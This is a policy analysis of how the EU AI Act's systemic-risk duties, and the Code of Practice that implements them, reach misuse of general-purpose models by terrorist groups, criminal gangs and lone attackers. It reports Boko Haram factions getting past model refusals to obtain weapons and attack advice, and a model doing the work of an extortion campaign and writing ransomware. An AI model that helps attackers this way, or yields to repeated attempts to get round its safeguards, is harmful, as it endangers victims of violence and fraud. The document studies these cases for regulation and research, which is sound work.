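# Regulating misuse of general-purpose AI models by non-state actors under systemic-risk rules

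## What do the systemic-risk rules require, and of whom?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V covers the models underlying those products, including large language models. Companies providing the most capable models have extra duties because EU legislators judged that these models could cause harm on a very large scale. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, large cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and the manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

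Several of those harms require someone who intends to cause them. Malicious use is the intentional use of a model's abilities to cause harm. The term excludes accidents, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose, and attacks on the model itself, such as the theft of its files. A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a lone attacker. Article 3 of the Act defines neither term. The legal definitions of the model, the provider and systemic risk determine how far the rules reach such people.

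### Models and providers

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, whether behind a paid subscription or as a download open to anyone. Models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping fall outside the definition until the company puts them on the market. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that smaller variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger ones they came from met the test.

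The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. The definition in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, an online copy of the Act, covers individuals and public bodies as well as companies, and it applies "whether for payment or free of charge". Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints with this year's amendments marked, covers providers that place a model on the Union market, wherever they are established.

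### What makes a risk systemic

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* prints next to the duties that depend on it, begins with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The word "specific" complicates the case for covering misuse, because it is hard to call a risk specific to the most capable models if a poisoner could get the same help from a library book or a much weaker model. Researchers use the term uplift for how much more able someone is to cause harm with a model than without it. An argument that some kind of misuse poses a systemic risk is largely an argument about uplift.

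The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, a test that reflects the Act's purpose as, in large part, a law about the single market. The impact can come from the model's reach, meaning how widely people use it, or from negative effects, actual or "reasonably foreseeable", on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. Misuse can qualify because foreseeable effects count. The definition doesn't specify who must cause the effect or whether they must intend it, so a deliberate attack with a model's help can qualify as readily as a malfunction, even if the provider didn't want the harm and it hasn't happened yet.

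Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products built on it and on to their users. A flaw in a model's safeguards (the measures that make it less useful to an attacker, such as refusals, monitoring or limits on access) fits this easily, since the same flaw is present for everyone who can reach the model. A single stabbing whose perpetrator consulted a chatbot fits much less well, because the definition concerns a capability that many people could exploit more than whether a particular crime took place.

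### How a model comes under the rules

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which are to be assessed with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Under the first route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ is roughly 10²⁵.

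A provider can work out the number before the model exists. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the procedure, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it, so a company planning a large training run may have to report long before it has anything to release. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, but the burden is on the provider to show this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays under the rules.

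Training computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and a poor one for what an attacker can do with it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations, and a model below the threshold could still be strong in one dangerous field. The second route, designation, covers such cases. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria. The Commission has mentioned evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. A provider that disagrees may request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and only for new reasons that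 have arisen since then.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes that necessary. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives the original figure of 10²⁵. It is harder to establish whether the Commission has designated any models. Article 52(6) requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but its web page for that article links to its guidelines and not to a list. Without a list, outsiders have to infer which models carry the extra duties from estimates of training computation and from what the companies disclose.

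### The four duties of Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic obligations, mainly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. (Some of the documentation duties do not apply to open-source models.) Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers play the part of an attacker and try to get harmful behaviour out of the model, and the provider has to document what it did.
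- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, along with the sources of those risks, whether they arise from developing the model, from placing it on the market or from its use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.
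- They must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for its physical infrastructure.

The second duty covers malicious use because it includes risks from a model's "use". A provider is responsible for risks that arise from how it built the model and from how other people use it, including people who violate the provider's terms. Cybersecurity also matters for malicious use because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the provider's monitoring.

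All four duties are loosely worded. The article contains no figure for acceptable risk, no list of required tests and no explanation of how much cybersecurity is "adequate". A provider that finds its model would help an attacker and adds a weak filter has arguably mitigated the risk to some extent. According to the European Commission, the law deliberately sets requirements in terms of results and leaves the technical solutions to standards and codes, which are easier to revise. This flexibility is useful because the tests of two years ago are already too easy, but it leaves much of the law's practical content in documents outside it.

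### The Code of Practice

The most important of those documents is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared in a process with many stakeholders. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is about systemic risk, and it turns the four duties into a procedure that begins with identifying risks, including CBRN and cyberattacks.

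Signing the Code brings a limited legal benefit. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested, and following one gives a provider the stronger benefit of a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers. A provider that follows neither is still bound by all four duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which in practice means building its own case and waiting to see if the Commission accepts it. The Code is therefore voluntary only in the sense that a provider can choose another way of proving compliance.

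Most of the large Western developers signed at least part of the Code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which signed the whole Code, and xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. A year later, the Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that "most of the relevant providers" had signed and were implementing the Code. That is the supervisor's own summary, and a signature commits a company to the Code without showing how well the company follows it.

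### When the duties apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The AI Office used that time for what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers sent information and discussed how they assess and reduce risks. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This extension matters less each month as newer models replace those older ones.

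The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, allowing fines and orders to restrict or withdraw a model. The first formal step came later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, reports that the AI Office sent requests for information to providers on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for such providers, contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" approach of the year before. The European Commission puts more emphasis on continuity, still treating dialogue as its first choice and reserving its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

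The delay to the EU AI Act reported in 2026 does not apply to the systemic-risk rules. It came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and concerns high-risk AI systems, a separate category. A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, such as choosing whom to hire or controlling part of a medical device, and Chapter III sets the rules for it. Systemic risk depends on what a model can do, whatever its provider intended.

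Most of the high-risk obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards companies were supposed to rely on. The deferral is limited to Chapter III. The lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna point out that the Chapter V obligations and the supervisory powers over model providers kept their original dates. But the amendments also expanded the AI Office's remit, which now includes certain AI systems that a model's provider builds on its own model.

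### Whom the rules do not bind

Article 55 imposes duties only on the provider. Someone who asks a model for help with a bombing or a fraud has no obligations under the article, though that person may well be committing a crime under existing criminal law.

There are good reasons to regulate the company rather than the attacker. The AI Office knows who the large providers are and can contact them, and the risk of a fine tied to worldwide turnover gives them a reason to comply. Providers also control what their models will answer and who gets access to them. An attacker is usually unknown until the attack, and someone prepared to risk a long prison sentence will not be deterred by a regulation on AI. But regulating providers means that the rules can affect malicious use only indirectly, through what providers do to their models and how closely they watch their users. An attacker can get around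 the rules by using a model whose provider ignores them or by running a copy that no provider controls any more.

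## How are violent and criminal groups using general-purpose models?

Duties on providers can reduce deliberate harm only if attackers use these models and gain something from them. Interviews with former fighters, police investigations and model companies' reports on banned users leave little doubt that attackers use the models, but there is much less evidence about what they gain.

### Organised armed groups

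Researchers studying jihadist use of AI used to rely mostly on traces that groups left on online forums and the messaging service Telegram, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Those traces suggested that groups used AI for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment. The method was biased towards such uses because groups publish their propaganda, while a commander who asks a chatbot about a jammed weapon leaves no public trace.

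Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy who had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, asked former fighters how the group used AI. Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria and the neighbouring countries, where the conflict has killed about 43,000 people. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State network, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS). Juelich's report, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, was published on 10 July 2026. It draws mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* (Mohammed, 2026).

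Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) also gives 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, but probably confuses the interviews with the events described in them. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, reports that the interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists who had last been active in 2024. The study therefore mostly covers models that are now about two years old.

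The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, all from well-known American developers, and DeepSeek, from a Chinese one. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives the fullest summary of how they used these tools. Before an attack, they asked for help identifying captured military equipment, repairing weapons and designing explosive devices. During operations they asked for tactical advice, and afterwards they reviewed what had gone wrong. Some of the uses were mundane. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes ISWAP members using a chatbot to work out how to get motorcycles across the trenches around fortified bases, and others learning to maintain stolen firearms. One former fighter explained the appeal to Juelich: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

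Juelich was more surprised by how the factions had organised this work. "They have really institutionalised it," she told the news agency AFP in an interview that eNCA carried as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Both factions had set up AI units of five to 20 people, who worked behind the front line, managed paid subscriptions and trained commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a model and sent back the answer. A faction organised this way keeps its ability to use the models when a skilled member dies or defects.

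Much of the expertise came from abroad. Former ISWAP members said that foreign jihadists, including Islamic State operatives, ran training sessions between 2023 and 2025. Roughly 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and remained available for questions. JAS also received training, through different contacts. According to the report, Islamic State has probably trained its other affiliates too, since it runs them as one network. This inference is reasonable, but interviews with people who left two Nigerian factions can't confirm it.

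The models sometimes refused to help with weapons, explosives and attack planning. Former members described these refusals as manageable, and trained users often got an answer eventually. HSToday notes that the study did not test whether the same users would succeed against current safeguards. The companies told *The New York Times* that their safeguards had improved greatly since 2024. ASIS International calls that debatable and cites later tests in which chatbots still helped with violent requests.

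Interviews are a good way to find out whether a practice exists. Twenty-seven people from two rival factions gave similar accounts of the tools, the training and the units, and they had no obvious reason to invent the same details. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to show. But the study can't establish how common the practice was, because the interviewees were people a researcher could reach and persuade to talk, not a random sample. Few fighters had access to the tools, so some interviewees must have been repeating what others told them. If the interviewees had all left by 2024, as ADF Magazine reports, they knew of any training in 2025 only secondhand.

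Interviews are an even weaker measure of effect. Former members said that their explosives had become more powerful and their attacks better coordinated, but the study does not measure how far AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International nevertheless treats the accounts as signs of uplift, quoting the report on complex drone operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". That quotation compares several improvements combined with just one, rather than a group that has AI with the same group without it.

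### Criminal gangs

The main evidence of criminal use comes from the companies that sell the models, which can read their users' conversations and sometimes publish reports on the people they ban. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes the best-known extortion case, in which a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless they paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The model searched for vulnerable systems, helped to break into them, sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal chose the scheme, gave the model standing instructions about preferred methods and directed it throughout. According to Anthropic,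 one person was doing work that would once have needed a team.

The same report describes a seller based in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written or repaired the program's essential parts without Claude. The seller found the customers and ran the business, but the customers had to break into their victims' computers themselves. This is one of the few published cases in which an investigator has directly judged what someone could have done without the model. Anthropic made that judgement itself by reading the conversations, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

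Fraud relies more on conversation than on code. Anthropic found a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered several AI models to people running romance scams, in which the fraudster pretends to love the victim and then asks for money. Claude supplied fluent, emotionally convincing messages, which matter most to fraudsters writing in a second language. People still had to find the victims, keep up the deception for weeks and move the money. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes scam operations using ChatGPT similarly, to translate and write messages. It also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them.

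In February 2026 Amazon, which sells cloud computing and its own AI models, reported on a Russian-speaking criminal, or small group of criminals, with limited technical skill. Over about five weeks they broke into more than 600 firewalls, devices that control traffic into a network, in over 55 countries. They used several commercial AI services to plan the campaign and write the tools. They got in because the owners had left the devices reachable from the internet with weak passwords. When the intruders met a properly defended network, they mostly failed and moved on to an easier one. The models let unskilled people attack far more networks, but apparently did not enable them to break into well-defended ones.

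OpenAI said in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic's extortion and ransomware cases suggest that the distinction between speed and ability is less clear. From a victim's point of view, a person who can do in a week what used to take five specialists a month has become more capable. Both companies also have reasons to present their findings as they do. A dramatic case shows that a company is vigilant and its product is powerful, while a reassuring summary helps with regulators. Neither company can see what criminals do with models run on the criminals' own machines.

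State operations differ from criminal ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The human operators chose the targets, built the system around the model and approved the important steps. A criminal gang can buy the same subscription but will rarely have comparable staff and infrastructure, so the case is poor evidence of what ordinary criminals can do.

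### Lone attackers

People acting alone have no foreign trainer or AI unit, so in theory they have the most to gain from a model that can patiently advise them on any subject. Small Wars Journal cites research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. The plotters used the tools to learn faster, do research, visualise scenarios and get interactive guidance. Part of the increase would have happened anyway, because far more people in general were using chatbots in 2025 than in 2023, and investigators had learned to look for chat histories on suspects' phones.

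Two American bombings in 2025 show how hard it is to interpret such chat histories. On 1 January, a serving special forces soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the model had given him publicly available information along with warnings. With years of army training, he probably needed little of it. In May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to the FBI, he had also used an AI chat program to look up explosives, but he had no such training. Whatever the chatbot contributed, the attack also required materials, and prosecutors charged a second man with supplying large quantities of the chemical used in the bomb. Chat histories have also turned up after several shootings, where the attackers needed no technical help with the weapon.

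Propaganda can affect lone attackers before they start planning. Broekaert and Clarke, who study Islamic State's use of new technology, have also examined radicalisation through chatbots. Such radicalisation is harder to document than a user asking a chatbot about explosives, because people adopt extremist beliefs for many reasons and a conversation with a chatbot is at most one of them.

### What experts consider established

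The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented. However, it finds little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. It also concludes with confidence that criminals and state-linked attackers use general-purpose models in real cyberattacks. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, since both can use a model to find the same software flaws. The report also finds that AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that documented real-world use for manipulation is not yet widespread.

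The report's most cautious claims concern biological and chemical weapons. Models can explain laboratory procedures at an expert level, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help. The report does not settle how much the practical obstacles, such as getting materials and learning to handle them, would still stop someone who had the information.

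The report came out in February 2026, five months before the Boko Haram study. That study adds much to what is known about conventional attacks but very little about unconventional ones. Some former members said they were open to weapons that cause mass casualties, but every use they described was conventional. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS predicts that terrorists will keep relying on commercial and open-source tools as these become part of everyday software, and that the effect is likely to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Boko Haram's experience fits that forecast fairly well. A cumulative effect can still kill many people when a group attacks all year round.

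### A pre-mortem on the first major attack

A pre-mortem is a planning exercise in which people assume that something has gone badly wrong and work backwards to the likely causes. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a large cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists with AI assistance. They examine which specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. Juelich is a co-author, so the paper and the Boko Haram study are not wholly independent. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, presents the paper as a warning that companies must act now.

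The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major attack may occur. Events could prove the predictions wrong, which is unusual in a field where many warnings are too vague to test. The scenarios show how a chain of individually plausible errors could lead to a disaster, though each additional step makes the whole sequence less likely. Who makes the errors also matters for regulation, because Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers. A mistake by a government, or by a distributor that merely passes on someone else's model, would largely fall outside it.

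The paper's scope leaves out the kind of violence with the most evidence. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the leading AI companies have put far more effort into CBRN threats than conventional ones, citing the companies' recruitment, risk reports and grants. It notes that terrorists using explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack did, and that there has never been a radiological or nuclear terrorist attack. The usual reply is that the worst possible biological attack would be so much larger that it deserves attention even if it is very unlikely. Both arguments can be right, since the first is about the harm terrorists cause now and the second is about the most they could ever cause.

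### From use to danger

It is tempting to go straight from "they used a model" to "the model made them more dangerous". The step requires a comparison between two quantities:

uplift = expected harm with the model − expected harm with the best alternative

There is usually an alternative, such as a search engine, a manual, an experienced comrade or a weaker model that anyone can download. Almost none of the cases above give any information about the second quantity, though all of them give some about the first.

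One of the Boko Haram accounts shows how hard it is to tell whether AI made a group's attacks more effective. A former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and that they then learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. The smaller attacks may well have gone better, but a competent commander might have learned the same thing from the losses without AI. The foreign trainers who brought laptops and taught the group to use AI may also have brought tactical experience, so any improvement after their visits could have come from the chatbot, the trainers or both.

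The factions assigned up to 20 people to a unit and limited access to those they trusted. Islamic State operatives supplied ISWAP with laptops and paid subscriptions, so that faction's own clearest investment was its members' time. Groups at war don't usually take capable people away from other work for something they consider useless, so these assignments are better evidence of the models' usefulness than enthusiasm in an interview. But they show what the leaders believed, and leaders can be wrong. Models also give wrong answers that sound confident, and a wrong answer about explosives could kill the person who follows it. Only survivors can be interviewed, so interviews probably make the advice look better than it was.

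Several kinds of evidence could show whether using a model made a group more capable. Conversation records, which only the provider of each service holds, would show what users asked, whether the answers were correct, and whether a short search would have found the same information. Military investigators could compare the remains of devices from before and after a unit received training, and check whether the changes match the advice. Since ISWAP's trainers visited different places at different times, researchers could also check whether attacks changed first where the training came first, and whether they changed in the same way in areas that had foreign visitors but no AI instruction.

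The effect of losing access would be just as informative. If an organised group's operations got worse after a company banned its accounts, the model had probably been helping. If the group carried on as before, it either had not needed the model or had quickly found another. The equivalent test in the criminal cases is whether the British ransomware seller could still repair the product after Anthropic closed the account.

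Controlled trials are the most direct way to measure how much a model helps an attacker. Researchers give one group of volunteers a model and another only the internet, then compare how well they complete a harmless version of a dangerous task. Random assignment means that, on average, the groups differ only in their access to the model. But volunteers lack a committed attacker's motive, time and tolerance for danger, so a trial can understate how much a model would help an armed group with a full-time AI unit. It can also overstate the help if the harmless version leaves out the hardest practical steps.

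## Which kinds of misuse do the rules cover?

Article 55 of the AI Act refers to "systemic risks" without listing any, and no article on general-purpose models mentions terrorism, poison or ransomware. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists systemic risks, and signatories must consider each one before they place a model on the market.

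### Four named risks and a search for others

Appendix 1.4 of the Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN attacks or accidents, at every stage from designing a weapon to using it.
- Cyber offence, which means "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids.
- Harmful manipulation, which means deliberately distorting what people believe or do, where the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.
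- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

Loss of control mainly concerns a model that acts against its operators' wishes. The other three are harms an attacker could use a model to cause.

For CBRN and cyber offence, the Code also gives a rough threshold. The risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing their potential impact, and the Code attaches no number to "significantly". Neither the CBRN passage nor the cyber passage mentions non-state or low-skilled actors. But lowering a barrier mostly helps people who could not get over it before, so the wording on barriers fits a novice or a small gang better than a state laboratory.

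The Code's glossary defines "non-state external threats" as attackers roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The term describes people who might break into the company, for example to steal the model, and sets no standard for misuse by customers.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then check each one against the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code's examples include risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content", such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent. Signatories must also consider how fast a harm could happen, whether it is reversible, and whether a few people could cause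 disproportionate damage.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe the four named risks as a mandatory minimum. The duty to look for other risks is weaker in practice because the provider decides whether an unnamed risk meets the definition, and it can avoid a good deal of testing by deciding that the risk doesn't. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) report considerable tension during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination. They doubt that providers will look much beyond the named risks. They are concerned with fundamental rights, but the same doubt applies to kinds of violence that the Code does not name.

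### Three plots and one definition

Providers assess types of risk rather than individual crimes, so each plot below represents all similar plots that a model could assist. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

"Specific" is the hardest word to apply. Hacker and colleagues set out three possible meanings. It could refer to a whole category of harm, such as bioterrorism, but then almost no risk would qualify, because older models can contribute to the same categories. It could also cover any risk that arises from something advanced models can do, such as writing text, which would include almost every risk. They conclude that under the law as it stands, a risk is specific if the most advanced models make the harm significantly more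 likely or more severe than less advanced models do. A risk that is about as high with an older model doesn't count, however high it is. The test resembles uplift, with weaker models as the baseline.

Suppose a novice with no training in biology asks a model for help with a dangerous pathogen. Hacker and colleagues cite chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a risk that exists with older models but may be much greater with the newest. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out such an increase. The Code's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its commitments, invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. An epidemic would affect the Union market because it closes workplaces and borders as well as killing people. Every product built on the model might also offer the same help. A signatory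 need not settle these questions before it starts testing, because the Code names CBRN.

Another fairly clear case is a gang that runs ransomware with an AI agent, a program that carries out long sequences of actions with little supervision. The newest models are much better than older ones at finding software flaws and working through long tasks, so the risk is specific to them in the sense Hacker and colleagues prefer. Ransomware disrupts trade directly when it stops a port or a factory, and many gangs can use the same agent. The gang does not have to be expert. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a small group of relatively unskilled hackers, without state backing, who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records.

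TheKEY phrase "large-scale sophisticated" may not cover cruder campaigns. The intruders Amazon described in February 2026 got into more than 600 firewalls through weak passwords, and a strict reading of the Code would exclude such a large but unsophisticated campaign. However, the Code also mentions "attack scaling" as one way a model could increase the impact of cyber operations, so a provider would struggle to defend such a narrow reading.

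In the third plot, a lone attacker plans a vehicle bomb in a European city and asks a model for advice. None of the four named risks covers this, because conventional explosives are not CBRN weapons. The Code's list of dangerous capabilities adds "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" to CBRN, but "such" suggests weapons comparable to those. The provider therefore has to apply the definition itself.

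The plot may not involve a risk "specific" to the newest models. Bomb-making instructions circulated long before chatbots, and a weaker model may be able to explain them about as well as the newest one, so a provider could reasonably conclude that its model adds little. The argument that the risk is specific would rest on what the newest models do better, such as correcting a particular person's mistakes over weeks of conversation. The risk would meet the requirement if a comparison showed that attackers with the newest models succeeded significantly more often than attackers with older ones. The former Boko Haram members' accounts contain no such comparison.

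The effect on the Union market is uncertain too. One bomb might kill dozens of people without noticeably affecting the European economy. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading, in which the Union market includes the fundamental rights that EU law builds into it, but the impact must still be significant. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "systemic risk" in a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. According to the DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, the court held that such risks "could affect a significant part of the population of the European Union". That ruling does not settle the meaning of the AI Act, and a single bombing would not obviously meet its test. But an attack can have consequences beyond the immediate damage. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France kept checks at its borders with other Schengen countries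 for years.

Whether the rules cover help with bombings depends largely on whether a provider counts one bombing or all the bombings its model could assist. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, which favours counting them all. So does the fact that the same model is available to every would-be attacker. But the European Commission describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm", which sounds more like one very large event than many smaller ones.

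Even on the generous count, the risk must remain specific to the most advanced models, and that gets harder to show as weaker models improve. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem", because a danger can stop counting as systemic once it becomes widespread, even though it is no smaller. A bombing could still lead to a serious-incident report, since the Code requires one when a model's involvement leads to someone's death. But the provider may not have tested beforehand whether its model could help someone carry out a bombing.

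### The Elcano review

*Risk without borders*, a review by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, is the most systematic attempt to measure the Act's coverage of misuse. It divides malicious use into nine kinds and finds four almost unregulated, four partly covered and one covered extensively. The table shows these findings alongside the Code and a ban that EU legislators adopted after the review.

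| Kind of malicious use | Elcano's verdict | Position under the Code and the 2026 ban |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Almost unregulated | The Code names CBRN |
| Rogue AI that someone releases on purpose | Almost unregulated | Loss of control overlaps with it |
| Autonomous weapons and military use | Almost unregulated | No change: the Act excludes military use |
| Concentration of power | Almost unregulated | The Code gives it as an example of a further risk to consider |
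| Disinformation and persuasion | Partly covered | The Code names manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Fake and abusive content | Partly covered | The ban covers systems that make certain sexual images |
| Fraud and scams | Partly covered | The Code does not name fraud |
| Cyber offence | Partly covered | The Code names large, sophisticated attacks |
| State surveillance and oppression | Extensively covered | No change |

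The review understates how well the rules cover biological weapons. It acknowledges that the general duties on risk management and incident reporting apply, but counts them as incidental coverage because the Act contains nothing more direct. That is accurate for the Act's articles, but recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and lower barriers to developing weapons, and the Code puts CBRN first on its list. Most large Western developers signed the Code, so for them this is among the most clearly covered kinds of misuse. The review also understates the coverage of cyber offence. The Elcano Royal Institute observes that the Act's cybersecurity provisions mostly protect AI systems from attack, whereas the Code also deals with attacks that models make possible.

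Three of the nine kinds of misuse have little to do with non-state actors such as terrorists or gangs. State surveillance is by definition something governments do, the review attributes concentration of power to governments and corporations, and autonomous weapons are largely a military matter. The only kind with extensive coverage is one of these three. The Code names or partly names four of the other six, but not fraud or abusive images.

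Fraud fits the Code poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues think that the named risks capture large-scale scams by AI agents. That is plausible for an operation that deceives millions of people. But harmful manipulation, the relevant named risk, has to target large populations or important decision-makers, and a romance scammer usually targets one person at a time. A provider could count together all the scammers who use its model, as with the bombings, but nothing in the Code clearly requires it to.

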